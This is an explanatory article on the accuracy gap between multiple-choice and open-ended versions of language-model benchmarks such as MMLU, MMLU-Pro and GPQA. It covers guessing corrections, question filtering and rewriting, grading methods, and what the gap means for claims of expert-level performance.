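# Accuracy gaps when multiple-choice benchmarks are converted to open-ended answering

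## Multiple-choice benchmarks, open-ended versions and why the difference matters

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of exam questions, each with a short list of possible answers, that researchers use to measure what a language model knows. The model picks an option, and its score is the share of questions it answers correctly. In an open-ended version, the model sees only the stem, meaning the question without its answer options, and has to write its own answer. Scores usually fall, sometimes by a lot. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical exam questions, withholding the options cut accuracy by 31.3 percentage points across twelve models, and all twelve did worse. The format gap is multiple-choice accuracy minus open-ended accuracy on the same questions. Few dispute that the gap exists, but there is much less agreement about what it means. Its meaning matters because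 claims that a model has overtaken human experts usually rest on multiple-choice scores.

A short mathematics question, printed as a sample from the benchmark in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), works in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats.

| | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Stem | How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100? | The same |
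| Options | (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22, (D) 23 | None |
| Correct response | B | 76 |

The answer is 76 because both ends of the list count. Test writers call the wrong options distractors, and 75 is a good one because anyone who subtracts 25 from 100 and stops there will get it. A model that sees the options can do the counting and then look for its result. But it could also rule out 22 and 23 as far too small and guess between the other two, or infer from two options differing by exactly one that the question is probably about an off-by-one error. Neither shortcut is possible without the options. The model has to produce 76 itself, and if it only subtracts, it answers 75 and is marked wrong.

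Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, describe the multiple-choice task as discrimination (picking the correct answer from a set) and the open-ended task as generation (producing an answer). Verification, which is judging whether one proposed answer is correct, is a third task. In their notation, every question Q has a set of correct answers, and generation succeeds if the response is in that set. The list question has very few correct answers, mainly "76" and "seventy-six", while a question about why a treaty failed could have an enormous number because every adequate paraphrase counts. Multiple choice replaces the set with one designated option, so the grader only has to compare letters.

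A multiple-choice question can be converted to an open-ended one only if its stem alone is specific enough to have one correct answer. The list question meets this condition, but one of the law questions that Hendrycks and colleagues print probably does not. In it, a salesman ignores a warning sign, goes up the driveway, is injured when a buried explosive charge goes off and wants damages from the landowner. Each option attaches a condition or a reason to its yes or no, such as whether the landowner meant only to deter intruders. Someone who saw only the stem could write a sensible paragraph of law that matched none of the options. Any open-ended version of a benchmark therefore depends on how its makers sort the questions and how they grade the free-form replies.

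### MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA

Much of the debate concerns three benchmarks. One is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. By then, models had reached human-level scores on two successive general language tests within about a year of each test's release, and the researchers wanted a broader measure of the knowledge a model picks up in pretraining, its initial training on very large amounts of text. Graduate and undergraduate students collected 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each has four options, so the chance level, the accuracy of uniform random guessing, is 25%. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, while the three smaller versions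 scored about 25%.

By the first half of 2024 the leading models had bunched together at 86% to 87% on MMLU, and the benchmark no longer separated them well. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, built a harder successor. They suspected, among other things, that having only three distractors let models find the answer by shortcuts. They first ran eight small models on MMLU and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four of them answered correctly. They then added science and engineering problems from other collections, for a total of 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines. GPT-4-Turbo wrote six more distractors for each question. Gemini-1.5-Pro flagged distractors that might be correct, and human experts reviewed those and removed the bad ones. In the final set, 83% of the questions have ten options and the average is 9.47, so random guessing would score a little above 10%. The gap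 between GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo grew from one point on MMLU to nine on MMLU-Pro.

Some MMLU-Pro questions were originally written without options. One of the added collections supplied problems with worked solutions, and another supplied questions with brief answers. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo extract short answers from the solutions, generated three distractors for each question, and checked the extracted answers by hand. Making these questions open-ended is closer to restoring them than to converting them. Questions from MMLU, however, came with four options, which their writers may have relied on to make clear what kind of answer was expected.

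GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues made, differs from both in that specialists wrote its questions specifically for the benchmark. According to the 2024 survey *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation*, it has 448 questions, all by domain experts in biology, physics and chemistry. Most published scores refer to a subset called Diamond, which has 198 four-option questions and a reputation for reliable answer keys. The benchmark's subtitle calls it "Google-proof". According to labindex, a third-party index of AI benchmarks, its makers wanted questions that skilled non-experts could not answer even with unlimited internet access. The questions were reportedly meant for experiments on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that may know more than they do.

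All three use multiple choice largely because open-ended answers are hard to grade. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that some researchers wanted evaluation to move towards generated text, but they chose multiple choice, arguing that generated text was notoriously hard to evaluate and had no standard metric. They took GPT-3's answer to be whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it assigned the highest probability, rather than having it write an answer out. Expert graders would have been far too slow and expensive for thousands of questions and dozens of models. Chandak and colleagues trace the multiple-choice format to Frederick J. Kelly, who introduced it in 1916 as a quick and objective alternative to marking essays and later warned that tests of this kind reduce learning to a hunt for shortcuts. Recent models can now do some of the marking themselves through answer matching, in which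 a model checks whether a free-form answer means the same as a reference answer.

### Knowing and guessing

Random guessing explains part of the format gap. A model that cannot work out the answers still gets some multiple-choice questions right by chance, but it gets almost no open-ended ones right. In the MMLU-Pro set-up, a model can gain marks by chance even without choosing an option, because the scoring script of Wang and colleagues picks one at random when it cannot find an answer letter in the output.

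The simplest way to correct for luck is the know-or-guess model. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share K of the questions and picks uniformly at random among k options on the rest. It gets all of the known questions right and one in k of the others, so its accuracy A is

A = K + (1 − K)/k

Multiplying through by k gives kA = kK + 1 − K, and solving for K gives

K = (kA − 1)/(k − 1)

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, applies this to Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small open-weight model from Google, on GPQA Diamond. The model's accuracy was 0.386 with four options per question, so K = (4 × 0.386 − 1)/3, or about 0.181. On this reckoning, it answered roughly 18% of the questions without guessing and guessed on the other 82%. A quarter of those guesses, about 20.5% of all questions, were right, so lucky guesses made up about 53% of its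 correct answers (0.205/0.386). Of its roughly 76 correct answers on the 198 questions, about 36 were not guesses.

The size of the correction depends heavily on the model's accuracy and the number of options. With ten options instead of four, the same accuracy of 0.386 would imply K = 0.318, and lucky guesses would make up only about 18% of the correct answers. A model that scores 90% with four options has K = 0.867, so lucky guesses add only about three percentage points to its score. Guessing can therefore explain a large format gap on a four-option test for a weak model, but not for a strong one.

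The same reasoning gives a fairer comparison between the two formats. If a model scores 80% with four options and 60% without them, its format gap is 20 points. Random guessing on the 40% of questions it missed in the open-ended version would add about 10 points, which accounts for half of the gap. The other 10 points are the guess-adjusted gap, the part of the format gap that remains after crediting open-ended accuracy with random guesses on the missed questions. Most of the disagreement is about this remaining gap.

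The know-or-guess model makes the strong assumption that a test-taker either knows the answer to a question or knows nothing about it. Real test-takers, human or otherwise, can often rule out an option. If Gemma could eliminate one distractor on every question it did not know, it would be guessing among three options, and the same accuracy of 0.386 would correspond to a K of only 0.079. Althoubi notes that partial knowledge pushes K below the figure the formula gives. The 18% is therefore better read as an upper estimate of what Gemma fully knew.

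However, a model that is confidently wrong can do worse than chance on a multiple-choice question. Chandak and colleagues give an example from MMLU-Pro about the total change in entropy when a sample of nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion. The answer is zero, because the surroundings lose the entropy that the gas gains. Gemma-3-27B, a larger version of the model above, calculated the change for the gas alone and answered 2.89 J/K in the open-ended format. Given ten options, it made the same calculation, found no match, and chose the nearest, 3.2 J/K. A random guess would have had a one-in-ten chance of being right, while Gemma's mistaken calculation gave it no chance.

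Althoubi's own measurements also suggest that wrong answers are not much like random guesses. He had each model answer every question eight times. On GPQA Diamond, two wrong answers from Gemma-3-12B to the same question agreed 62% of the time, compared with the third expected if its errors were spread evenly over the three distractors. This is a reason to treat K as a rough correction for luck rather than a measurement of knowledge. It does not by itself refute the formula, which requires only that guesses succeed one time in k on average across the test. A model that favoured option A when guessing would also meet that requirement, provided that the correct answers were spread evenly across the four positions.

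### Who is the expert?

The gap matters for oversight research, which uses multiple-choice scores to compare models with people as well as to rank models. An expert overseer is a human specialist who checks or corrects a model's answers. An overseer who knows more than the model can simply mark its answers, but one who knows less may miss its mistakes and needs an indirect method, such as having the model break its reasoning into steps that she can inspect. Researchers test such methods by sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model that is more capable than they are but less capable than experts, and the experts then check the result. GPQA suits this design because experts score far higher on it than non-experts. Inspect Evals reports 65% for PhD-level experts, and the survey reports 34% for skilled non-experts. But the design works only if the model's ability falls between that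 of the two groups. If a model scored above the experts on multiple-choice questions but below them on open-ended ones, a researcher who looked only at the multiple-choice score would wrongly conclude that the experts could no longer check its work.

Which score to believe depends on what causes the gap, and there are three main views. The first is that the options inflate scores by letting a model reach correct answers it could not have produced from the stem, so the open-ended score is closer to what the model can do. The second is that much of the gap comes from the conversion and the grading, because many stems do not determine a single answer without their options, and graders then mark reasonable replies as wrong. The third is that multiple choice, despite its faults, is still a sound measure of what a model knows, because recognising a correct answer among good distractors draws on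 largely the same knowledge as producing it.

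## The case that answer options inflate scores

The view that answer options inflate scores starts from a difference between benchmarks and ordinary use. A multiple-choice question includes the correct answer among its options, but someone who asks a chatbot a question usually does not know the answer, and so cannot supply a list that is sure to contain it. If a model gets 87% of a set of questions right with the options and 75% without them, people who ask those questions without options get the 75% accuracy, and the other 12 points depend on a list they cannot provide.

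Answer options may inflate scores even when a model isn't exploiting flaws in the test. A model that makes a calculation error may recheck its working if its result is not among the options, much as seeing a rare disease on a list may remind a doctor to consider it. These abilities are useful, but they don't help a user who asks an open question.

The argument depends on two premises, that people mostly use models without options and that the models really can't produce the answers they lose marks for. The first premise is fairly safe. Some users do supply options, such as a pharmacist who asks which of three drugs in stock a patient can take, but even then there is no guarantee that exactly one is right. The second premise is harder to establish, because unclear question stems and grading errors can also lower an open-ended score.

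### Nine datasets without their options

Myrzakhan, Bsharat and Shen (2024) made an early large comparison in *Open-LLM-Leaderboard*. They objected to multiple-choice leaderboards because models tend to favour particular option letters and because small models score so close to 25% on MMLU that it is hard to distinguish them. To build a leaderboard from open-ended questions instead, they started with 41,955 multiple-choice questions from nine datasets, including MMLU, ARC (school science questions), medical exam questions and several tests of everyday reasoning.

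The researchers first had to find the questions that still made sense without options. GPT-4 classified each question as suitable or unsuitable, and the researchers then read 100 that it had accepted and 100 that it had rejected. About 5% of the accepted questions did not work without options, while about 40% of the rejected ones did, and GPT-4 had often rejected those only because they contained a phrase like "which of". The researchers therefore added a second pass, in which GPT-4 scored questions from 1 to 10 on how well they could be answered from the stem alone, and they restored rejected questions that scored at least 5. This left 23,839 questions, or 57% of the original number. The number from MMLU fell from 14,042 to 7,784.

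GPT-4 also graded the answers. The researchers gave it the question, the model's answer and the text of the correct option, and instructed it to accept extra information as long as the answer didn't contradict itself or the correct option. To check its grading, they graded 100 randomly chosen responses themselves. Cohen's kappa between their grades and GPT-4's was 0.83, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

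All five models in the main comparison scored lower on all nine datasets when the answer options were removed. GPT-4 fell from 87.28% to 74.77% on MMLU, and Claude 3 Opus fell from 97.50% to 75.47% on ARC. The average drop was about 25 points, or about 22 excluding HellaSwag, whose questions ask how a scene continues and so allow many reasonable answers.

Myrzakhan and colleagues also gave the open-ended questions to ten small models of roughly one to two billion parameters. The best, a version of Qwen1.5, got 21.68% right overall, and eight of the ten got less than 10%. On the MMLU questions, none got more than 17.52%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing on the multiple-choice version. Even people who doubt the larger claims about inflation can accept that removing the options has the advantage of eliminating this chance score.

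### How much of the gap is guessing?

The same floor lifts the scores of strong models, though by less. The guess-adjusted gap, E, takes it out:

E = A_MC − [A_open + (1 − A_open)/k]

Here A_MC is accuracy with the k answer options, and A_open is accuracy without them. The term in square brackets is the multiple-choice score expected from random guessing on the questions missed without options.

GPT-4's open-ended accuracy on MMLU (A_open) is 0.7477, so it missed 25.23% of the questions in that format. Guessing among four options would get a quarter of those right, adding 6.3 points for a predicted multiple-choice score of 81.1%. GPT-4 actually scored 87.3%, so guessing accounts for about 6.3 points of its 12.5-point format gap and something else accounts for about 6.2.

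The result varies a lot between datasets and models. Myrzakhan and colleagues measured the accuracies below, and the last column applies the formula to them.

| Model and dataset | Options | Multiple choice (%) | Open-ended (%) | Format gap (points) | Guess-adjusted gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, MMLU | 4 | 87.3 | 74.8 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU | 4 | 71.3 | 65.4 | 5.9 | −2.8 |
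| Claude 3 Opus, ARC | 4 | 97.5 | 75.5 | 22.0 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4, WinoGrande | 2 | 84.1 | 66.2 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4, PIQA | 2 | 96.4 | 61.6 | 34.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4, OpenbookQA | 4 | 94.3 | 60.3 | 34.0 | 24.1 |

Guessing explains nearly all of GPT-4's gap on WinoGrande, a test in which the model fills a blank in a sentence with one of two candidates. On MMLU, the expected gain from guessing is larger than GPT-3.5's entire gap, which leaves a negative figure. GPT-3.5 did worse with the options than its open-ended score plus random guesses would predict, which can happen when a model is confidently wrong. The average drop of 25 points therefore overstates the case for inflation, because a good part of it comes from lucky guesses, and that part varies by model and benchmark.

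A large gap remains on the other datasets, but some of it may not be inflation. OpenbookQA consists of elementary science questions, yet GPT-4 gets only 60% of them right in the open-ended format, compared with 75% on MMLU, which includes university-level material. Loosely worded stems are a likely reason, and they could matter on MMLU too. If 5% of the MMLU questions did not work without their options, in line with the researchers' manual check, and GPT-4 missed all of these but would have got clearer versions right, its open-ended accuracy would be 5 points too low. Its guess-adjusted gap of 6.2 points would then be nearly 4 points too high (three quarters of 5).

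The formula treats every guess as blind, so the guess-adjusted gap still includes the benefit of ruling out options. Whether that benefit counts as inflation is debatable. A defender of multiple choice can reasonably argue that ruling out an option takes knowledge, but a user who provides no options gets no benefit from it. For predicting what users will experience, it seems right to count the benefit as inflation.

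### Chatbots and the day's news

Models newer than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus still show the gap on medical questions. *From Small to Large* tested twelve models, and each had a statistically significant drop in accuracy when the options were removed. GPT-5.6 Luna remained the strongest without options, but its accuracy still fell sharply. However, the questions came from established datasets, so the models may have seen some of them in training with the options included.

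Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, largely avoided this problem by using questions about news only hours old. Every day for two weeks in February 2026, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 five-option questions from the latest reporting of each of six regional BBC services, in six languages. The questions covered details such as which city would host a round of peace talks and how many detainees had been moved from Syria to Iraq. Six commercial chatbots answered with web search on, and four got more than 90% right.

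To find out how much the options contributed, the researchers ran the whole procedure for one more day, in April, both with and without options. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on which of three models graded the answers. All three graders agreed on 805 of the 850 answers. Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 points, Grok 4 lost 13 and GPT-4o-mini lost 22, but the chatbots' ranking did not change. Random guessing among five options would account for about 6 points of the overall drop, leaving a gap of 10 to 11 points.

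Careless distractors are unlikely to explain this remainder. Gemini 3 Flash was instructed to use near-miss figures, misattributions and similar errors so that chatbots could not rely on elimination. Yet when Suzgun and colleagues switched off web search in a separate multiple-choice test, models still picked the right option 51% to 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, even though the events had happened after the models' training data ended. Some of the questions depended on older background facts, such as when a Turkish district had split from its neighbour, and a well-informed reader can often tell which place or figure is most likely. Without a matching open-ended test, we cannot say how much of the models' accuracy depended on seeing the options.

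The format comparison covers a single day, and Gemini 3 Pro answered only 100 of the 150 questions, so its 11 points are not strictly comparable with the other figures. A more serious limitation is that each question's reference answer comes from one particular BBC article. In the main test, one Hindi article put the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, while English-language sources said 10% to 12%. A chatbot that found the English figure while answering an open question would have no indication that a different figure was expected, and its answer would be marked wrong despite having a published source. Agreement among the graders does not rule out this problem, because they all used the same reference.

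Real users may get correct answers less often than in the open-ended test, because their questions are often vaguer than the test questions, which gave the date and asked for one precisely described detail. For this reason, Suzgun and colleagues treat multiple-choice accuracy as an upper bound and think performance in real use is probably at or below the open-ended level.

### Choosing a number or calculating it

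Grading takes less judgment when the answer is a number. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested models on 670 four-option problems from AtmosSci-Bench, an atmospheric science benchmark. The problems came from 67 templates, each with ten different sets of inputs. In option mode, a model saw the four choices and returned a letter. In code mode, it saw only the question stem and had to write a Python program. The researchers ran the program and compared its output with the answer key.

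They ran both modes on Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash. For the other three models, they ran only code mode and used AtmosSci-Bench's own option-mode scores. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 as reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

| Model | Option mode (%) | Code mode, within 5% of key (%) | Code mode, within 20% of key (%) | Guess-adjusted gap (points) | Guess-adjusted gap without faulty problems (points) |
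|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5 | 60.0 | 61.9 | 23 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.5 | 53.0 | 55.7 | 22 | not available |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 49.6 | 53.0 | 15 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1 | 43.3 | 45.8 | 29 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.3 | 27.2 | 29.6 | 16 | not available |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 57.0 | 19.3 | 21.9 | 16 | not available |

The last two columns apply the guess-adjustment formula to the published accuracies, using the generous 20% tolerance. Ran and colleagues correct for guessing slightly differently. They use the know-or-guess formula to calculate the share of questions a model knew from its option-mode score, then subtract its code-mode accuracy. If D is their result and E is the guess-adjusted gap, then E = (1 − 1/k)D. With four options (k = 4), their figures are a third larger than the guess-adjusted gap, so they report inflation of 12 to 39 points while the table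 shows 9 to 29.

Most of the wrong answers in code mode were far off, so near misses do not explain the gap. Widening the tolerance from 5% to 20% raised accuracy by only 1.9 to 3.4 points. When a model's program gave a value that was far off, the model often reached the same wrong value in option mode and then chose the nearest option, sometimes after noting that the value was not listed. Gemma-3-27B did this with the nitrogen question and chose a wrong option. In the atmospheric problems, however, the nearest option was often correct, and the model got full marks for a failed calculation. This clearly inflates scores, although Ran and colleagues do not say how often it occurred.

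Faulty answer keys may explain part of the gap. When the researchers audited AtmosSci-Bench, they judged 19 of the 67 templates defective because independent solvers either agreed on a different answer or could not agree on one. Dropping those templates raised code-mode accuracy by 6 to 18 points but option-mode accuracy by only 2 to 6, and it cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's guess-adjusted gap roughly in half. The published percentages imply that on the 190 dropped problems, Gemini chose the keyed option about 89% of the time but calculated a value within 20% of the key only about 17% of the time. Its low code-mode score on those problems is weak evidence of its ability to calculate, because a correct program would often have failed too. An advocate of the inflation view can still point out that the options led Gemini to answers it had not derived, some of them probably wrong.

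Code mode also tests programming, so Ran and colleagues say that for the weakest models in the comparison, the gap is best read as an upper limit on the effect of the format. On 436 problems of their own, models that could program scored about the same whether they wrote code or worked out the answer in prose. GPT-5.5 without its reasoning setting, for example, scored 90.8% with code and 88.1% in prose. Programming is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of 9 points or more in stronger models, but this check used different problems from the ones that produced the gap.

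The marking also differs. When a problem asks for several quantities, a program has to get all of them right to pass, whereas a single correct letter earns full credit. Part of the gap in the table therefore comes from stricter marking, which Ran and colleagues do not separate from the effect of the options.

### Video questions and the choice of threshold

Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, found some of the largest gaps, on six benchmarks of questions about videos. Gemini 3.6 Flash lost 10.5 points on the least affected benchmark and 58 on the most affected, EgoSchema, where its accuracy fell from 80.6% to 22.6%. But these figures depend on a threshold the researchers chose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each open-ended answer from 0 to 100, and they set the threshold for a correct answer at 80. Averaged over all their systems, benchmarks and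 graders, the format gap was 29.1 points at that threshold, 13.0 at 50 and 42.2 at 90. The results are good evidence that accuracy drops, but they are poor evidence of how much, because the gap more than triples between the lowest and highest of these thresholds.

They also scored the open-ended answers without a threshold, by having a model match each one to the option closest in meaning, or to none if nothing fitted. On LVBench, a benchmark of long videos, Gemini still scored 16.4 points lower this way than when it was shown the options. Human annotators then reviewed LVBench and changed the answer key for about a fifth of the questions. With the new keys, the gap was 14.7 points. Faulty keys therefore explain much less of the gap here than they do for the atmospheric problems.

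In another experiment, Piercy and colleagues tested three systems that search through a video in several steps before answering. They hid the options during the search and revealed them only when the system had to give its final answer. In all 18 comparisons, accuracy either exceeded the score with options shown from the start or fell no more than 3.4 points below it. The options evidently did little to guide the search and helped mainly with the final answer. This is mixed evidence for the inflation view. The systems needed the options to score as well as they did, as the view predicts, but they had often gathered enough evidence to recognise the right answer once they saw it.

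### Which models lose most?

The amount by which options raise scores appears to vary between models, so subtracting a constant from every multiple-choice score would not correct for it. In the news test, the weakest chatbot lost the most, and *From Small to Large* reports a similar pattern, with options making smaller models look closer to larger ones than they are. Its results also suggest that models with extra training on medical data rely on the options more than general models do. If so, exam scores could mislead anyone using them to choose a medical model. On MMLU, however, Myrzakhan and colleagues found the opposite order, with GPT-4 losing about twice as many points as GPT-3.5. On the atmospheric problems, DeepSeek-V4-flash scored 8 points higher than GPT-5.5 with options and 7 points lower without them.

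Guessing widens the gap between multiple-choice and open-ended accuracy most for weak models. Strong models have more partial knowledge to use when choosing among the options, which may widen their gap too. Which effect is larger probably depends on the questions, so open-ended accuracy has to be measured directly, not estimated from multiple-choice scores.

In the comparisons on the nine datasets, the news, the atmospheric problems and the videos, the same models answered the same questions in both formats, so a harder set of questions cannot explain the drops. But the graders checked each open-ended answer against the option marked correct in the multiple-choice version, so some of the drops may come from good answers that were marked wrong because they differed from that option.

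## The case that conversion and grading produce much of the gap

A model can know the answer to a question and still be marked wrong on an open-ended test. The stem may not make clear what kind of answer the examiner wants, or it may have several correct answers when the answer key lists only one. Sceptics of the inflation view argue that such losses account for much of the format gap and are weak evidence about what a model knows.

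Some question stems can't be answered without their options. Myrzakhan and colleagues give the example of an MMLU question that asks "Which of the following statements is true?" and then lists four separate claims about mathematical relations. They contrast it with a question that sets x to 1 and asks for the value in Python of x shifted left by three bits. A programmer can work out that the answer is 8 without seeing any options.

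Other questions seem fine without their options, but the replies are hard to grade. An MMLU-Pro biology question, which Chandak and colleagues reproduce, asks which components of eukaryotic cells (cells with a nucleus) are missing from a bacterial cell. The correct option lists the nuclear membrane, histones, the mitotic spindle, the Golgi apparatus, mitochondria and the endoplasmic reticulum. "A nucleus, mitochondria, lysosomes and a Golgi apparatus" would be a good answer from a student, but a strict grader would reject it because it omits three items on the list. The same student would probably pick the right option if she saw it. In the overall scores, her lost mark would look the same as one lost through ignorance.

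### HellaSwag

The clearest example is HellaSwag, which asks how a scene continues. GPT-4 scored 90.98% with the answer options and 24.35% without them, a loss nearly twice as large as on any of the other eight datasets that Myrzakhan and colleagues used. They attribute the loss to the questions. Someone who carries a ladder to a wall might climb it, steady it or call for help, and a grader with only one reference continuation will reject most sensible replies.

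The order of the models supports this explanation. With options, Claude 3 Opus came first, followed by GPT-4, Mistral Large, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5. Without options, the order was reversed, with GPT-3.5 first at 29.99% and Claude last at 20.79%. GPT-3.5, the weakest of the five models, is unlikely to be the best at continuing a scene. More likely, the open-ended score mostly reflects how often a continuation happens to resemble the reference.

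Leaving HellaSwag out, as the researchers did on their leaderboard, cuts GPT-4's average gap from 27.4 points to 22.5. The more worrying problem is that 3,915 HellaSwag questions passed a filter meant to remove questions like them. They make up about a sixth of the final collection, far more than the 5% error rate the researchers found in a manual check before the second pass. The instructions to GPT-4 were also lenient. In the first pass, the researchers told GPT-4 to try completing unfinished sentences from its own knowledge, and a HellaSwag stem is in effect an unfinished story. In the second, where 5 out of 10 was enough to pass, the scoring guide gave a 6 to a pair of statements about group theory with no question attached.

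### Choosing questions that stand alone

The simplest filter discards any stem that contains a telltale phrase such as "which of the following". It wrongly discards some questions and wrongly keeps others. It would discard a question asking which of the following best describes the structure that collects urine, though most people could answer "the bladder" without seeing the options. It would keep "Goya created this work while", which has no telltale phrase but could be completed in many ways.

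Most researchers therefore have a language model judge each stem. The share of MMLU-Pro that passes depends on how strict the instructions are. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, applied the two-pass filter of Myrzakhan and colleagues but noted that it lets through many questions that don't work without options. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, used one prompt to reject subjective or incomplete stems and another to reject stems with more than one correct answer. Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rate stems from 1 to 10 and kept those that scored at least 8. Two people then reviewed 800 of these.

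| Method | MMLU-Pro questions kept |
|---|---|
| Two-pass model filter (Raman and colleagues) | 7,130 of 12,032 (59%) |
| Model checks for completeness and a unique answer (Liu and colleagues) | 489 of 1,000 (49%) |
| Model rating of at least 8 (Chandak and colleagues) | about 5,500 of 12,000 (46%) |
| Human review of questions rated at least 8 (Chandak and colleagues) | 493 of 800 (62%) |

The last row is strong evidence for the sceptics. Even after the strictest model filter in the table, the human reviewers rejected 38% of the questions. The rate was high partly because the 800 questions were balanced across subjects, and so included more law and history than the filtered pool, and because a question survived only if both reviewers accepted it. Standards also differ between reviewers. Liu and colleagues checked a sample from their own filter and reported only 4% false positives on MMLU-Pro.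 Still, if only a model has screened the questions used to measure a gap, many of them probably have good answers other than the reference.

To avoid disputes about grading, Raman and colleagues also kept only questions whose free-text answers a program could extract and check without a language model. This makes the marking more reliable but discards many otherwise usable questions.

### Rewriting the rest

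Filtering discards about half of MMLU-Pro. Liu and colleagues try to save more of it by rewriting the questions, with a system they call ReVeL (Rewrite and Verify by LLM). A model sorts each question by the kind of answer it needs and rewrites it to suit:

- About 40% of their MMLU-Pro sample needs a number. A question about a refrigeration cycle, for example, now specifies that the power should be in kilowatts and that the reply should consist of two numbers separated by a comma.
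- About 20% needs a name or other short term, and the model lists acceptable variants in advance, such as "BMW" and "Bayerische Motoren Werke".
- About 21% needs a sentence or so, which a language model grades.
- The remaining 20% makes no sense without the options. The test-taker sees every option as a separate statement and has to mark each one true or false.

Simple rules can therefore grade nearly 80% of the sample. This mixture of rules and model grading was right on 98.5% of 600 responses from four benchmarks, compared with 97.3% for a language model grading everything. The rules sometimes fail on notation because no list of variants covers every possibility. For example, a range of values can be written with a dash, a tilde or the word "to".

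Rewriting the questions appears to shrink the gap considerably. When Liu and colleagues deleted the options from the MMLU-Pro questions that passed their filter, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, fell from 53.4% to 27.6%. On the rewritten sample it fell from 49.1% to 39.0%, so the gap was 10 points instead of 26. For the 3-billion-parameter version, the gap shrank from 18 points to 9. The two comparisons use different questions, so clearer wording doesn't account for all of the improvement, but the size of the change suggests that it matters a great deal.

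However, a rewritten question may be easier than the original stem. The new version of the Goya question asks what professional position he held when he created the work. From this wording, the model can infer that the answer is a job, which rules out two of the original options, political exile and studying antiquity in Rome. A gap measured on questions like this could be too small.

The true-or-false questions have the opposite problem. A model has to judge every statement correctly to get the mark, and an MMLU-Pro question usually has ten. Liu and colleagues converted questions from another benchmark in the same way and found that GPT-5 had marked more than one statement true in 72% of its wrong replies. In multiple choice, it would have had to pick the best of those statements, and it might well have picked correctly. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 67.6% on the rewritten MMLU-Pro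 sample, but a fifth of that sample used this stricter format, so the 17-point drop does not measure only the effect of hiding the options.

### Adding options instead of removing them

The complaint about incomplete stems does not apply to another experiment by Liu and colleagues. They took SimpleQA, a set of factual questions written to have a single, indisputable short answer, and added five distractors to each question. GPT-4.1 drafted the distractors with human help. Models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored much higher with the options, and the gain was larger than random guessing would add.

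One question asks for the year in which Dr William Schwartz discovered that the antibiotic sulfanilamide also acts as a diuretic in heart failure. Without options, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 1937. Given a list of years, it reasoned that 1937 was the year of another doctor's observation and correctly chose 1949. The stem was equally clear both times, and a year is easy to grade. How much the options help depends on the distractors, and badly chosen ones would exaggerate the effect. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that conversion causes the entire gap.

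Their training experiments suggest the same thing. After reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's multiple-choice score on MMLU-Pro rose from 39.5% to 47.4%, while its open-ended score fell from 21.1% to 20.4%. The gap grew by nearly 9 points although the stems had not changed, so poor stems cannot explain the growth. The effect was inconsistent. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the gap grew by less than a point on MMLU-Pro but by 9 points on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images.

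### Three ways to grade an answer

Graders can be too strict or too lenient, but only strictness makes the gap look larger than it is. Exact matching is the strictest method. It compares the reply with the reference answer character by character, so it rejects every paraphrase. Symbolic matching is less strict and accepts equivalent mathematical expressions, such as 1/2 and 0.5. A language model can grade ordinary prose in two ways. As a judge, it sees only the question and the reply, so it has to know enough to tell whether the reply is right. In answer matching, it also sees the reference answer and doesn't need that knowledge.

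Chandak and colleagues compared these methods on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the answers, and a symbolic checker supplied the grades that the researchers treated as correct. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which removes the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

π = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e), where P_e = ((p + q)/2)² + (1 − (p + q)/2)²

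Here P_o is the share of answers on which the graders agree, and p and q are the shares that each grader marks correct. If each marks half the answers correct, chance agreement P_e is 0.5. In that case, 86% agreement would give a π of 0.72, and 98.5% agreement would give 0.97.

DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98 as a matcher but only 0.72 as a judge without the reference. The far smaller Qwen3-1.7B reached 0.97 as a matcher, so access to the reference evidently mattered more than the size of the grader. Multiple-choice results on the same problems had a π of just 0.26, and in 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the correct option but had failed to produce the answer.

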